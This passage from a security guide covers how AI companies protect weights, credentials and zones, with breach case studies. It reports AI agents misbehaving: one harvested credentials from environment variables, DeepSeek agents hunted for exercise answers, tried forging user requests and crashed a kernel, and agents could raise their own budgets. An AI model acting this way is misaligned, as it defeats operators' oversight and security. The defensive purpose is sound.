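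Some providers offer a stricter version of the service, which responds only after a preliminary request. This stops outsiders who trick a web application into fetching the address for them, but code already on the machine can usually make the preliminary request too. A simple test of the block is to contact the address from an ordinary notebook, which should fail. A few jobs are likely to break when the block is introduced, because some software libraries use the service without their users knowing. The common mistake is then to reopen access for the whole cluster instead of just the affected job.

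### Temporary rights and a second person's approval

Administrators need their full powers for only a small part of the week. With temporary elevation, an engineer who has to repair the storage system requests extra rights for a stated reason and duration, and loses them automatically when the time is up. An engineer who holds these rights for three hours a week has them less than 2 per cent of the time. During the rest of the week, a thief who steals the account gets only everyday permissions.

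Requiring approval for temporary access becomes less effective if approvers accept every request within seconds, or if engineers request eight hours of access every morning just in case. When someone makes the same request daily, their role should probably include that access, or the task should be automated. The company also needs an emergency account for when the approval system is down, and any use of that account should alert the security team immediately.

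Access to model weights should require approval from more than one person, so that a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account cannot obtain them alone. Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for this access among its measures when it tightened its protections for the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Few other controls work as directly against insiders, a threat that RAND's SL2 does not cover.

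In a sound access process, the requester specifies the exact model file they need, where it will go, why they need it and for how long. A colleague from another team approves the request from their own device. The system issues a credential only after that approval, and the credential works only for that file and expires. The system enforces these steps because a written policy alone would not stop someone who means harm.

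Two-person approval has several ways round it:

- An administrator of the approval system may be able to approve their own request, so changes to that system need two people as well.
- An evaluation job may read weights all day under its service identity, so whoever can edit the job's code can copy them. The second approval has to cover changes to that code.
- Checkpoints and backups may be outside the rule altogether.

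The human weakness is harder to fix, because people tend to approve what a trusted colleague asks for. A security team can test for this by occasionally submitting an implausible request. The main drawback is delay, which is tolerable if few staff need the file. The 30-employee company from the previous section has no reason to guard public weights this way, but it could require two people to approve any bulk export of patients' letters.

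### Remove rights that nobody uses

Permissions accumulate because people request new ones but rarely ask to have old ones removed. Programs also keep access they no longer need. Sharma and Sedai found that 51 per cent of the workload identities they observed in production were completely inactive. The figure calls for some caution, since they don't say how many they observed and Microsoft sells products that monitor such identities, but identities are commonly left in place after the job they served has ended. An intruder who finds one can use it without disrupting anyone's work.

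Each month, teams can list the rights that every identity has used in the past 90 days, disable the others, and delete them a month later if nobody complains. Disabling them first matters because some rights are needed only for rare events, such as an annual audit or a recovery from backup. Asking managers to review long lists is less reliable, since many will approve every line. Rights that expire automatically don't require a review meeting.

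### Vaults, scanning and rotation

Some services accept only fixed keys, so a company will always have secrets to protect. These belong in a vault, a server that stores them encrypted, releases each one only to approved identities and logs every release. A job can prove its identity to the vault with a signed statement from the cluster instead of another password. Some vaults can also create a new database password for each job and delete it afterwards.

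A vault cannot protect a secret after releasing it. Many jobs then put the secret in an environment variable, a named setting that programs in the same container can usually read. The agent in the *RSIGym* experiment found its credentials by listing these variables. A safer design keeps the secret outside the container, in a small relay that adds it to approved requests as they leave. The job can then use the service without ever having the secret, and the relay can also refuse requests that exceed a budget.

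Secrets still leak. In November 2025 the security company Wiz reported that 65 per cent of 50 leading private AI companies had leaked working secrets on GitHub, often in old versions of files or deleted copies of repositories. In its 2026 survey, GitGuardian counted about 29 million new secrets in public GitHub code during 2025, and found that leaks of credentials for AI services had risen 81 per cent in a year. Both companies sell tools that find leaked secrets, and their counts don't show how many secrets thieves used.

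Scanning tools look for text that looks like a key, and the better ones check whether the key still works. They are most useful before a developer saves code to a shared repository, but they should also cover old versions, saved notebook output, logs and support messages. They miss secrets that never enter a shared system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* describes how the AI coding tool Cursor stored keys and session tokens on developers' own machines, where any installed extension could read them. LayerX, which found the flaw, rated its severity 8.2 out of 10. Cursor reportedly replied that users were responsible for defining trust boundaries, and the flaw was still unfixed on 28 April 2026.

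Deleting a leaked key from a file does not help, because copies remain elsewhere. The owner has to rotate the key, which normally means issuing a new one, moving every program to it and then cancelling the old one. After a known leak, the owner should cancel the old key first, even if that breaks something. Scheduled rotation also uncovers keys whose users nobody can name. The usual mistake is forgetting to cancel the old key, which the owner can detect by trying to log in with it.

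Microsoft provided the best-known example of a link that was too broad and lasted too long. In 2023, Wiz's researchers found that a link Microsoft's AI team had posted on GitHub to share open-source models gave access to the team's whole storage account. It exposed 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' workstations with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Visitors could also change and delete files, so an attacker could have planted code in the models that others were downloading. The link was set to expire in 2051. A read-only link to one folder would have served the same purpose. Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it.

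### Treat AI agents as identities of their own

An agent that a researcher starts from a laptop often runs under the researcher's account. It can open everything the researcher can, and its actions appear in the logs as the researcher's. Most people use a small part of their permissions and know which uses would get them into trouble. An agent may try anything that helps with its task, as the one in *RSIGym* did.

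Each agent should have its own identity, with only the access rights it needs for its task and none that the researcher lacks. Suppose a researcher can read the code and customer records of two projects, and asks an agent to fix a bug in one project. The agent needs that project's code and perhaps a small test file, so it should not be able to read the customer records or the other project's code. The log should record both the agent and the person who started it, so that a person is accountable for the agent's actions.

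An agent also must not be able to change its own limits or the monitoring of its work. This covers its budget, permissions, network rules and log settings, and the instructions of any second system that reviews its behaviour. Many companies keep such settings in a code repository, and an automatic job applies any changes made there. An agent that can write to the repository can therefore raise its own budget, even if its listed permissions don't include changing its budget. The settings should be in a repository that agents cannot write to, and a person on another team should approve changes.

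Narrow access also matters for agents that start other jobs or agents. If a new job can have more rights than the agent that created it, the agent could use that job to get around its own limits.

For a pipeline like ROME's, where four kinds of agent prepared the training data, narrow identities might look like this:

| Agent's task | May read | May write | Should not be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
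| Draft exercises | Selected bug reports and code | Draft exercises | Open the raw corpus as a whole |
| Build and test the software setup | Drafts, internal package mirror | Setups, test results | Approve an exercise for training |
| Review the result | Drafts, setups, test results | A verdict | Edit what it reviews |
| Record attempts | Approved exercises | New recordings | Alter or delete earlier recordings |

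With these limits, a single misbehaving agent cannot both write an exercise and approve it.

Agents with narrow rights get stuck more often, and researchers who have to approve every small step will stop reading the requests. Granting routine rights in advance and reviewing what the system refuses works better. Repeated refusals may mean that a task needs another permission or that an agent is looking for things it shouldn't have, such as the registry's password, so a person has to read them.

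Secrets can also accumulate in traces, the records of agents' sessions. A trace can include every file the agent opened and every setting it printed, and companies keep traces to train later models.

### Vendors and the Fireworks AI breaches

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The company runs open models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder used the credentials to read environment variables from evaluation jobs in a limited number of customers' accounts. The variables contained keys and tokens that those customers had stored as secrets.

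At first, Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, it reported that the breach had affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. It has not explained how the intruder obtained Fireworks' internal credentials.

Later in October, an intruder got into Fireworks through one of its suppliers, a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. The provider was attacked on 23 October. The next day, the intruder used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised workload there, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). An unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) said the breach included tens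 of thousands of files, some with customer data. A Fireworks customer could therefore lose data through a company it had never dealt with.

Fireworks links the activity to criminals who steal access to AI models and resell it. They can sell a key even if it gives no access to data. Greig quotes Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. A spending limit on each key would cap these losses.

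Three customers have described their incidents, and each had given Fireworks a different kind of access. No public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

Uber had built a separate cloud storage environment for its supplier's work. On 7 October, someone used the supplier's valid credentials to take images of driving licences, along with names, addresses and dates of birth. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, reports that the theft affected 149,346 people and identifies the supplier as Fireworks. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, reports that Uber confirmed the supplier's identity, but Delgado (2026), in *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor*, wrote two days later that it had not.

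The separation appears to have worked, since Uber says the stolen credentials opened none of its other systems. But Uber's monitoring did not alert its cloud security team "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials", in the company's words, quoted by Delgado. Delgado recommends alerts for valid logins from new places or with unusual volumes of data, and deleting a supplier's copies once the job no longer needs them. Deletion might have helped a good deal here, because the storage held both the licence images and the text already extracted from them.

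The dates also suggest that a customer cannot rely on its supplier to warn it in time. If Fireworks was the supplier, it had found the misuse of its credentials a day before the intruder reached Uber's data. The supplier told Uber on 9 October. Uber then cut its data connections, and on 13 October its investigation found that the intruder had accessed personal information, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). As of its November notice, Uber had found no misuse of the data.

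Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how an apparently least-privilege key gave an attacker a way into other Cursor systems. Cursor had given Fireworks the key to a read-only storage area that held traces from coding agents, and a few traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used those credentials to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, which held archived source code, customer support data and more credentials. One of the credentials found there allowed the attacker to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the cache that supplied Cursor's extension marketplace. The copy was available for about 11 hours on 29 October, and at most 5,000 users may have received it.

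A read-only key had thus given the attacker access to other people's secrets and, through them, the ability to change software on users' machines. Most of the traces dated from 2025, so the credentials in a typical trace would have been at least nine months old. A one-hour token would have expired long before. Cursor's separation of its main product held. The attacker never entered the separate code system from which the company releases its own application, and no release signing keys leaked.

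Cursor afterwards replaced all credentials in use across its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure. It extended secret scanning beyond code to other internal data and, where possible, restricted credentials to the networks they were meant for. The network restriction helps against an attacker who uses a stolen key from outside those networks, but it would not necessarily stop one working from inside the supplier, as the intruder on Fireworks' development machines was on 24 October.

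Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had used Fireworks to run open models and to classify how customers used its AI features. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers took chat transcripts from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be attributed to a customer. Notion heard of the incident on 2 November but learned only on 6 November that its customers' data might be involved. It disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it had there.

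Contractors and outside evaluators need similar limits, since a group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts on how developers can safely let outsiders test leading models whose weights are not public, before and after release. Their seven categories of risk include credential compromise and access persistence, and time-bound access is among their principles. They also rate the risks of six types of access, from sending a model questions to working with its internals or the computers it runs on. An evaluator who only needs answers from a model should get an interface to it and an account that expires with the contract.

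However, tighter limits can undermine an evaluation. Hurel and colleagues warn that developers already restrict access for security reasons and leave evaluators without the information they need. A company can often let evaluators see more without letting them take more away, for example by having them run tests on its own machines.

The company should keep a list of every key, account and storage area it has given each supplier, and use a separate credential for each purpose. It should also practise cutting a supplier off. Cursor had to move all its model traffic away from Fireworks while still investigating, and a company that has never practised this may find that its own product stops working when it cancels the supplier's key.

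## Separate research, training, testing and production

Even a careful company will sometimes give an account too much access or lose a credential it had forgotten. Separating environments limits the damage. Uber's separate storage appears to have done this when someone used a supplier's stolen credentials.

The usual method is to divide systems into zones. A zone is a group of systems with the same purpose and level of trust, such as everything used for evaluation. Many companies separate zones with only a firewall, but a firewall works at just one of the layers where an intruder might cross.

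### Six layers of separation

A cloud account, in the sense used here, is a company's subdivision at a cloud provider, with its own machines, storage, permissions and administrators.

| Layer | What it stops that the others may not | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | A research administrator changing production's settings | Anyone who administers both accounts |
| Network | A job contacting another zone's machines, including those that require no login | Anything sent over a permitted connection or through the cloud provider's public interfaces |
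| Cluster | An intruder who controls one cluster's control plane starting jobs in another zone | Attacks on storage or accounts that both clusters use |
| Storage | A job with broad reading rights opening another zone's files | Copies that somebody saved in the wrong place |
| Identity | A valid login for one zone working in another | People and programs with rights in both |
| Encryption key | Someone reading a stolen disk or backup | Any program that the key service allows to decrypt |

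A flaw in Google's Vertex AI, a service for training and running models, let an outsider replace a customer's model through cloud storage, without access to the customer's network or logins. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how Google's upload software chose a default storage name from the customer's project ID and region. Storage names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so an outsider who worked out the name could claim it first. The software checked that the storage existed but not who owned it, so it would upload the customer's model to the outsider's storage. The outsider could then replace the model with one that ran hostile code when the customer deployed it. Google added a random element to the name on 31 March 2026 and an ownership check on 15 April. The Hacker News (2026) counted this as Vertex AI's second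 flaw with predictable storage names that year, and advised customers to update the software in notebooks and training pipelines as well as in production.

Another Vertex AI flaw was in the identity layer. The service's notebooks could run with a particular user's full identity instead of a narrow service identity. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* (2026) reports that an attacker could steal those credentials from a user at another company and take over the account. A firewall around the notebook offers little protection once an attacker has credentials that carry all of the user's access.

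Separate cloud accounts are usually the best place to start. Each has its own identities, storage and network settings, and providers mostly charge for what runs in an account, not for the account itself. Separate clusters cost more, so a company may want to reserve them for production and for code it doesn't trust.

### Name the zones, list the flows and deny the rest

The procedure is short, although the second step can take weeks:

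1. Assign every system and dataset in the inventory to one zone.
2. Ask each zone's owner what has to arrive from other zones and what has to leave, and record the reason and the format. A few weeks of network records will reveal flows that the owners forgot, such as a monthly backup.
3. Block all traffic between zones, then open the listed flows one at a time.
4. Make models and data pass a check before they enter a zone that trusts them more.

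DeepSeek, the Chinese AI laboratory, uses a strict version of this separation for code that its models write during training and evaluation. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that isolates trusted GPU servers from untrusted sandboxes. Every request to create a sandbox or run a command in it goes through one gateway service, the only permitted path.

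Most companies need more than two zones. With research, training, evaluation, a model registry and production, each zone could send something to the other four, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 possible directed links. Six are enough:

| From | To | What may cross |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training | Reviewed code and job settings |
| Training | Registry | Candidate models |
| Registry | Evaluation | Candidate models |
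| Evaluation | Registry | Pass or fail verdicts |
| Evaluation | Research | Scores |
| Registry | Production | Approved models |

The table shows which way content travels. Firewall rules usually show which machine may open a connection, and the content can travel in the opposite direction. For example, when a production machine fetches its model from the registry, the firewall lists a connection from production to the registry, but the model moves from the registry to production. Someone who reads only the firewall rules could conclude that nothing enters production.

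With 14 links closed, the remaining six still connect most zones indirectly. Research sends code to training, training sends a model to the registry, and the registry sends it to production. An intruder in research might therefore get a hostile file into production in three steps, even though no rule links research directly to production. Research, training, the registry and evaluation also form a loop, so each can reach the other three, which makes 12 pairs. Each can also reach production, which brings the total to 16 of the 20 possible pairs. The other four are those that would start in production.

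Restricting what the links can carry helps more than removing another one or two. If the programs that receive scores and verdicts accept only a number, or a model's ID with "pass" or "fail", those links cannot carry code. A false verdict could still get a bad model approved, so the evaluation zone needs protection too. The other four links connect nine pairs of zones, because research can reach four zones, training three and the registry two. The route from research to production needs checks because it can't be removed without preventing the delivery of new models.

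### Promote models and data through a checked step

Promotion means moving a model or dataset into a more trusted zone after it passes those checks. A small service that neither the sending nor the receiving team controls should carry it out. For a model, the steps might be:

1. The training job puts the candidate in an intake area, with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.
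2. The promotion service copies the candidate to storage that the training zone cannot write to, and confirms that the hash matches.
3. The service checks the file format, and the evaluation zone tests that copy.
4. Someone who did not train the model approves it.
5. The service signs the hash with a key that no other system holds. Production refuses any model without a valid signature.

A company has to copy the file before testing it, or an intruder can swap the file after it passes. In Unit 42's demonstration, Google's system read the file about 2.5 seconds after the customer uploaded it, and the replacement took 1.4 seconds. A check before the upload would have found nothing wrong, but comparing hashes when the system loaded the file would have exposed the swap, since the original was 601 bytes and the replacement 2,945. ETSI already requires developers to publish hashes for the model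 components they make available to others, and a company can use the same method between its own zones.

A hash shows that a dataset hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but not that the data was good or that nothing extra came with it. At DeepSeek, AI agents build many of the exercises that other agents later attempt on the same platform. Huang and colleagues use separate accounts for building and attempting exercises, and delete leftover build files before packaging an exercise so that the package doesn't include the answers. These precautions were justified because agents searched the platform's files and logs for answers and tried to forge requests from users.

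Engineers are most likely to bypass the promotion service in an emergency, when it is slow and they copy a model into production by hand. This creates a second route into production that nobody checks, and it tends to stay open. A faster procedure for urgent releases, with fewer tests but the same signature, makes the bypass less tempting. The promotion service also needs strong protection because it can write to several zones.

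### How a shared service joins separate zones

Suppose all five zones can read from and write to one store of container images, the packaged files from which containers start. A compromised production job could then overwrite an image that a training job later starts from, even though no rule lets production send anything to training. Each zone's permissions look reasonable on their own, but together they let every zone affect every other through the store. If only a separate build service can write to the store, the zones can no longer affect one another this way, although an intruder in the build service could reach all of them.

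Wiz found a store of this kind in 2024 at Hugging Face, where customers could host small applications. The running applications were well isolated, but one customer's build job could read and overwrite other customers' images. In a separate test, the researchers uploaded a hostile model, obtained the identity of the machine that ran it from the metadata service, and reached secrets that could have given access to other customers' models. Wiz worked with Hugging Face on fixes and recommended requiring a login even for internal image stores.

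The same team tested SAP AI Core, where customers of the German software company SAP train and run models. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes an attack that started from an ordinary training job. A proxy, a program that relays and filters traffic, kept the job off the internal network. The platform blocked jobs from running as administrator but allowed one to run under the proxy's user ID, which the network rules exempted. Once past this single barrier, the researchers found six file stores that required no login and held customers' code and training data. A deployment server that also required no login let them become administrators of the whole cluster, where they could read customers' cloud credentials.

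SAP received the report on 25 January 2024 and released its first fix on 16 February. The researchers bypassed that fix within two weeks, and SAP had resolved all the reported problems by 15 May. No customer data was compromised. SAP had separated its customers at the network layer but trusted everything inside the network. Wiz judged that better protection on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

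Replicate, which also hosts models, had a similar problem in January 2024, when Wiz showed that a hostile model could read sensitive traffic on a shared internal network. According to a summary of Replicate's post, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* by nickstenning, the company responded within 24 hours by encrypting internal traffic and removing some network privileges from customers' containers.

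Shared log stores, task queues, backup systems and package mirrors can all connect zones that should be separate, as OpenAI's shared package service did in the July 2026 breach. The owner of each service should know who can write to it, who reads what they write, and whether it keeps each zone's files apart.

### Containers, virtual machines and dedicated machines

Workloads from different zones or customers may also share a physical machine, and their separation then depends on the container or virtual machine each one runs in. Containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on starting sandboxes quickly, warns that a single kernel flaw can compromise every customer on the server. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts faster than a full one but still has its own kernel. An intruder who compromised that kernel would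 still have to break the software that runs the virtual machine to reach other workloads.

AI work adds a weakness because containers need extra software to use a GPU. On most AI platforms that software is NVIDIA's container toolkit, and in 2025 researchers found a flaw in it (CVE-2025-23266, severity 9.0 out of 10). Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a helper program with full privileges on the host ran whenever a container started, and that it accepted settings from the container's image. A hostile image could use those settings to take over the host and reach every other workload on it. The attack arrived inside the image, so the host didn't have to be exposed to the internet.

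The researchers reported the flaw in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. Toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 are vulnerable, and 1.17.8 has the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official record, includes an 18 July entry from CISA that lists no known exploitation.

An earlier flaw in the same toolkit, fixed in version 1.16.2, had much the same effect. In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe using it against two hosting companies. At Replicate, escaping the container gave them the password to a central task queue, through which they could have read or altered other customers' prompts and results. At DigitalOcean, they found cluster credentials on the host, listed more than 700 machines, and could reach customers' models, source code and secrets. Both companies worked with them on fixes. The researchers work for Wiz, which sells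 cloud security, but their advice to put a second barrier, such as a virtual machine, around containers doesn't require buying Wiz's products.

| | Containers | Virtual-machine sandboxes | Dedicated machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | One kernel flaw can expose every workload on the machine | Each has its own kernel, so an intruder has another barrier to break | No other zone uses the hardware, though network and storage links remain |
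| Cost | Lowest | More memory and slower starts | Highest, since each zone needs its own machines |
| Use of accelerators | Easy to share, usually through one common driver | Usually a whole chip or a fixed part of one | Chips sit idle when their zone has no work |
| Suitable for | One team's trusted code | Code from AI agents, strangers or customers | Unreleased weights and the most sensitive data |

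Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek have run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server, so the stronger isolation of microVMs cut the number of sandboxes by about three quarters. Letting microVMs share one copy of common files can narrow the gap, and in the team's tests it reduced peak memory use by 40 per cent. DeepSeek also runs its containers inside virtual machines, so that an escape from a container does not give direct access to the physical server. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), a review of published studies, calls this combination a practical balance for many shared systems.

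A separate kernel is useful even when nobody is attacking. One DeepSeek agent searched every file it could find, opened one that triggered a kernel bug, and crashed the kernel. Ordinary containers share a kernel, so a crash like this would stop every other job using it.

MicroVMs are a sensible default for running untrusted code. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, lists Amazon's cloud and the hosted agent services E2B and Vercel among their users. It adds that a sandbox's security also depends on how well it is built, so a vendor's claim to use microVMs is only weak evidence that its product is secure.

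### Sharing one accelerator

Accelerators are expensive, so companies often want to split a single chip. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one into partitions, each with its own share of memory and processing power. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, tested how well the partitions isolate programs from each other on the GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU. They found that all partitions share a set of counters that track which data the GPU uses most, and the containers using them share one driver. A program in one partition could identify, with 94 per cent accuracy, which of ten GPU workloads was running in another by watching which of its own counters that workload displaced. It could also estimate how many tokens a language model was processing, with an average error of 4.6, by timing delays in the shared driver.

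Two cooperating programs could use the counters to pass messages between partitions at about 8,500 bits a second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take roughly 30 years to copy, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds. The attack therefore threatens keys much more than models, and it requires a hostile program in both partitions. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share the chip's high-speed link. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't need customers to share the link. The risk is probably acceptable for two research teams in one company, but an unreleased model should not share a chip with code run by outsiders.

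Splitting a chip in software is more flexible but slows the work. In *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025), two such systems reduced performance on an A100 by 18.5 and 9.2 per cent. Both kept the memory of four simultaneous users separate but controlled each user's share of processing power only approximately. Confidential computing can protect data on shared hardware, but the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) notes that encrypting memory slows programs and makes sharing that memory more complicated.

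A dedicated machine avoids these problems but wastes chips whenever it sits idle. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of an A100 at three to four dollars an hour, so an eight-chip machine that is idle for 12 hours a day wastes about $290 to $380 a day. That is a large expense for a team experimenting with public models but a very small one for a laboratory guarding weights that took months to train.

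### What one data scientist's account could reach

Managed training platforms such as Microsoft's Azure ML and Amazon's SageMaker put notebooks, computing power, storage and the model registry behind one login, so one account may cross several zones. In one of the IBM tests on Azure ML, Hawkins and his colleagues tricked a data scientist into approving a login. With that account, and without an administrator's password, they could list the workspaces in each of the company's Azure subscriptions, download a registered model and replace it with a version containing their own command. When the company deployed the altered model, the command ran on the machine that served it.

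Other tests began with different access:

| Access the testers had | What they could read | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only rights to SageMaker and its storage | Complete registered models | Nothing |
| Read-only rights to SageMaker, full rights to its storage | The same models | Model files, and so what ran at deployment |
| Administrator rights to SageMaker | Credentials, code and data on notebook machines | Start-up scripts, which gave full control of those machines |
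| A token for the code repositories | Training code | A project file that the training system then fetched and ran |

Read-only rights to SageMaker did not protect the models from tampering, because the same credentials could change the model files in ordinary storage. An administrator who checked only the registry's permissions would have missed this. The testers used the repository token to cross the link from research to training in the five-zone plan. Once the altered project file ran, they controlled a training machine, and such machines often hold credentials for the tracking server or the company's data stores. Having a second person review code before it crosses that link could have stopped them.

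Earlier research by Hawkins and Thompson, *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, showed that valid credentials were also enough to take models or training data from Azure ML, Vertex AI and BigML. All this work assumes that the attacker already has a credential or can get one. It shows what an attacker can do with a stolen account on these platforms, but does not measure how often criminals steal one.

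Hawkins recommends a separate account for training systems, restrictions on the storage behind the registry, and checks that detect altered models. Under the five-zone plan, the data scientist's account would have permissions only in the research zone. The registry's files would be in another cloud account, and only the promotion service could write to it.

### Production data, shared clusters and debugging

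Researchers sometimes need production data. Suppose doctors complain that a company's summaries of patients' letters keep leaving out drug doses. The company's researchers can't fix this without seeing some of the letters that were summarised badly. Removing names may not be enough, since a letter about a rare disease in a small town can still identify the patient. It is safer to have two or three named researchers work on the letters in a small closed zone that only reviewed results may leave. The company deletes the letters when the work ends.

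A general link from production to research would undo much of the separation. It would close a loop through research, training, the registry and production, and raise the number of connected pairs from 9 to 16. The link carries much less risk if production can send only plain text and the receiving program never runs any of it.

Shared clusters are harder to avoid because idle chips are expensive. One compromise is to assign each machine to a single zone at a time and wipe it before it changes zones. If wiping takes 20 minutes and a machine moves twice a day, it loses less than 3 per cent of its time. But the zones still share a control plane, and at DigitalOcean, credentials from one machine gave access far beyond that machine. Research and training can reasonably share a cluster this way, but production and untrusted code should have their own.

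Separation doesn't always leave more chips idle. DeepSeek used to run the software that directs its agents inside its GPU training jobs. Whenever another job took over the GPUs, that software stopped, and DeepSeek had to work out where each agent had got to from a log of commands. With DeepSeek-V4.1, it moved the software to the sandbox platform, outside the pool of shared GPUs. Most of the agents' code doesn't need a GPU, and the GPUs can now switch to other work while the agents' sessions wait.

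Debugging creates pressure to make exceptions to this separation, because engineers want to log in to the machine where a training run failed. They can diagnose most failures from the logs and the job's settings, which the training zone can send out automatically after a filter removes secrets. For the rest, they can use temporary access rights and a recorded session that blocks file copying. Crash files should stay in the zone where the crash happened because they save whatever was in memory, which may include model weights or patients' letters.

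### Signs that separation exists only on paper

A company can have a tidy diagram of its zones and very little separation. Several signs are easy to check:

- A credential issued for research also works in evaluation or production.
- One deployment tool or administrator account can change every zone, and people use it for everyday work.
- Network records show regular traffic between zones that the list of flows doesn't include.
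- Temporary exceptions have no end date, or nobody remembers who asked for them.
- Customer records or production models turn up in researchers' folders.
- A model is running in production without a promotion record, or its hash differs from the approved one.

A lack of access requests is another sign that the environments may not be properly separated. Researchers who work across real boundaries occasionally need something from the other side and ask for it. If a year passes without such a request, they may have a way around the boundary that the security team doesn't know about.

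## Limit outbound connections and contain code written by AI agents

A thief who has copied a model inside a company's network still has to get it out, so blocking egress, the network traffic that leaves an environment, is the company's last chance to stop the theft. Limits on outbound connections also protect outsiders. If a workload starts attacking a hospital's website, such a limit may be the only thing that stops the attack before it reaches the hospital's own defences.

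Many companies block incoming connections and leave outgoing ones open. This stops outsiders from connecting to a machine, but any program already on it can send whatever it can read to an outside address. That is a poor default for AI development, where machines run third-party packages and code that an agent has just written.

### Five designs and the paths they leave open

A company can cut workloads off from the network completely, allow only approved destinations, or send requests through a server it controls. A caching proxy, for example, fetches web pages and files for workloads and keeps copies, as a package mirror does for software. The loosest design lets workloads contact anything and records what they do.

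Closing the direct route out is not always enough, because there may be an indirect path, which runs through a permitted shared service.

| Design | Research it permits | Path it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Training and testing with data and software already inside | Results, logs and checkpoints that a person or another system later copies out |
| Approved destinations | Work with named services, such as one code host | An outsider's account at an approved service |
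| Caching proxy | Reading public web pages and downloading files | Data inside the requests, or a flaw in the proxy |
| Package mirror | Installing public software | The mirror's own internet connection |
| Full access with logging | Anything, including agents that browse the web | The direct route |

Most training runs can do without network access because they seldom need anything new once their data and software are in place. Administrators often leave DNS, the service that translates domain names into IP addresses, on by habit. DNS may forward a job's queries to outside servers, so a supposedly offline job can still send out short messages in its queries. An internal DNS server that resolves only the names of internal machines prevents this.

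Where the provider allows it, a list of approved destinations should name the company's own accounts rather than the provider's whole service. In the Vertex AI flaw that Unit 42 found, Google's software could upload a customer's model to an outsider's storage. That storage was also in Google Cloud, so a list that approved all of Google's storage would have allowed the upload. Lists also tend to grow, and entries are easier to remove if each has an owner and an end date.

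Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy can normally identify the site a workload contacts but can't read the data sent. The company can have the proxy decrypt the traffic and refuse uploads, but the proxy then handles every password that passes through it and needs protection as strong as the vault's. Even if the proxy refuses uploads, a workload can still send out some data in the address of a page it requests. For a sensitive zone, the company can limit the proxy to pages that staff have already stored in it.

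A mirror that fetches packages on demand connects to the internet whenever a workload requests a package it does not have. A workload that exploits a flaw in the mirror may gain the mirror's internet access. OpenAI's sandbox failed at its shared package service in July 2026. Staff can instead fill the mirror from a separate machine, so that the mirror has no outside connection, but researchers then have to wait for any package that was not included.

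Logging outbound connections does not block them, although the logs may help investigators later. Logging alone is defensible on a machine that has nothing worth stealing and runs only code that a person has read, but few machines used by AI agents meet the second condition.

In the five-zone plan from the previous section, training could have a pre-filled mirror and no other outside service, while evaluation could have a connection only to the model under test. Research probably needs a proxy and a short list of allowed destinations, which is a good reason to keep unreleased weights out of that zone. Every zone should start with all outbound traffic blocked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists this default for its computing clusters among the results of a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026.

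### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Some outbound connections have to stay open, but a company can limit their speed. The time it takes to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) at 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The table also includes the company that summarises patients' letters, assuming it holds 100,000 letters of 5 kilobytes each.

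| Outbound limit | One terabyte of weights | 500 megabytes of letters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 7 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 67 minutes |

Researchers who mostly send text would hardly notice such a limit, since one megabit a second is enough for roughly 30,000 tokens of English. However, it does prevent them from sending checkpoints to another site. A very low limit also slows downloads, because the receiving machine has to keep sending acknowledgements for the data that arrives.

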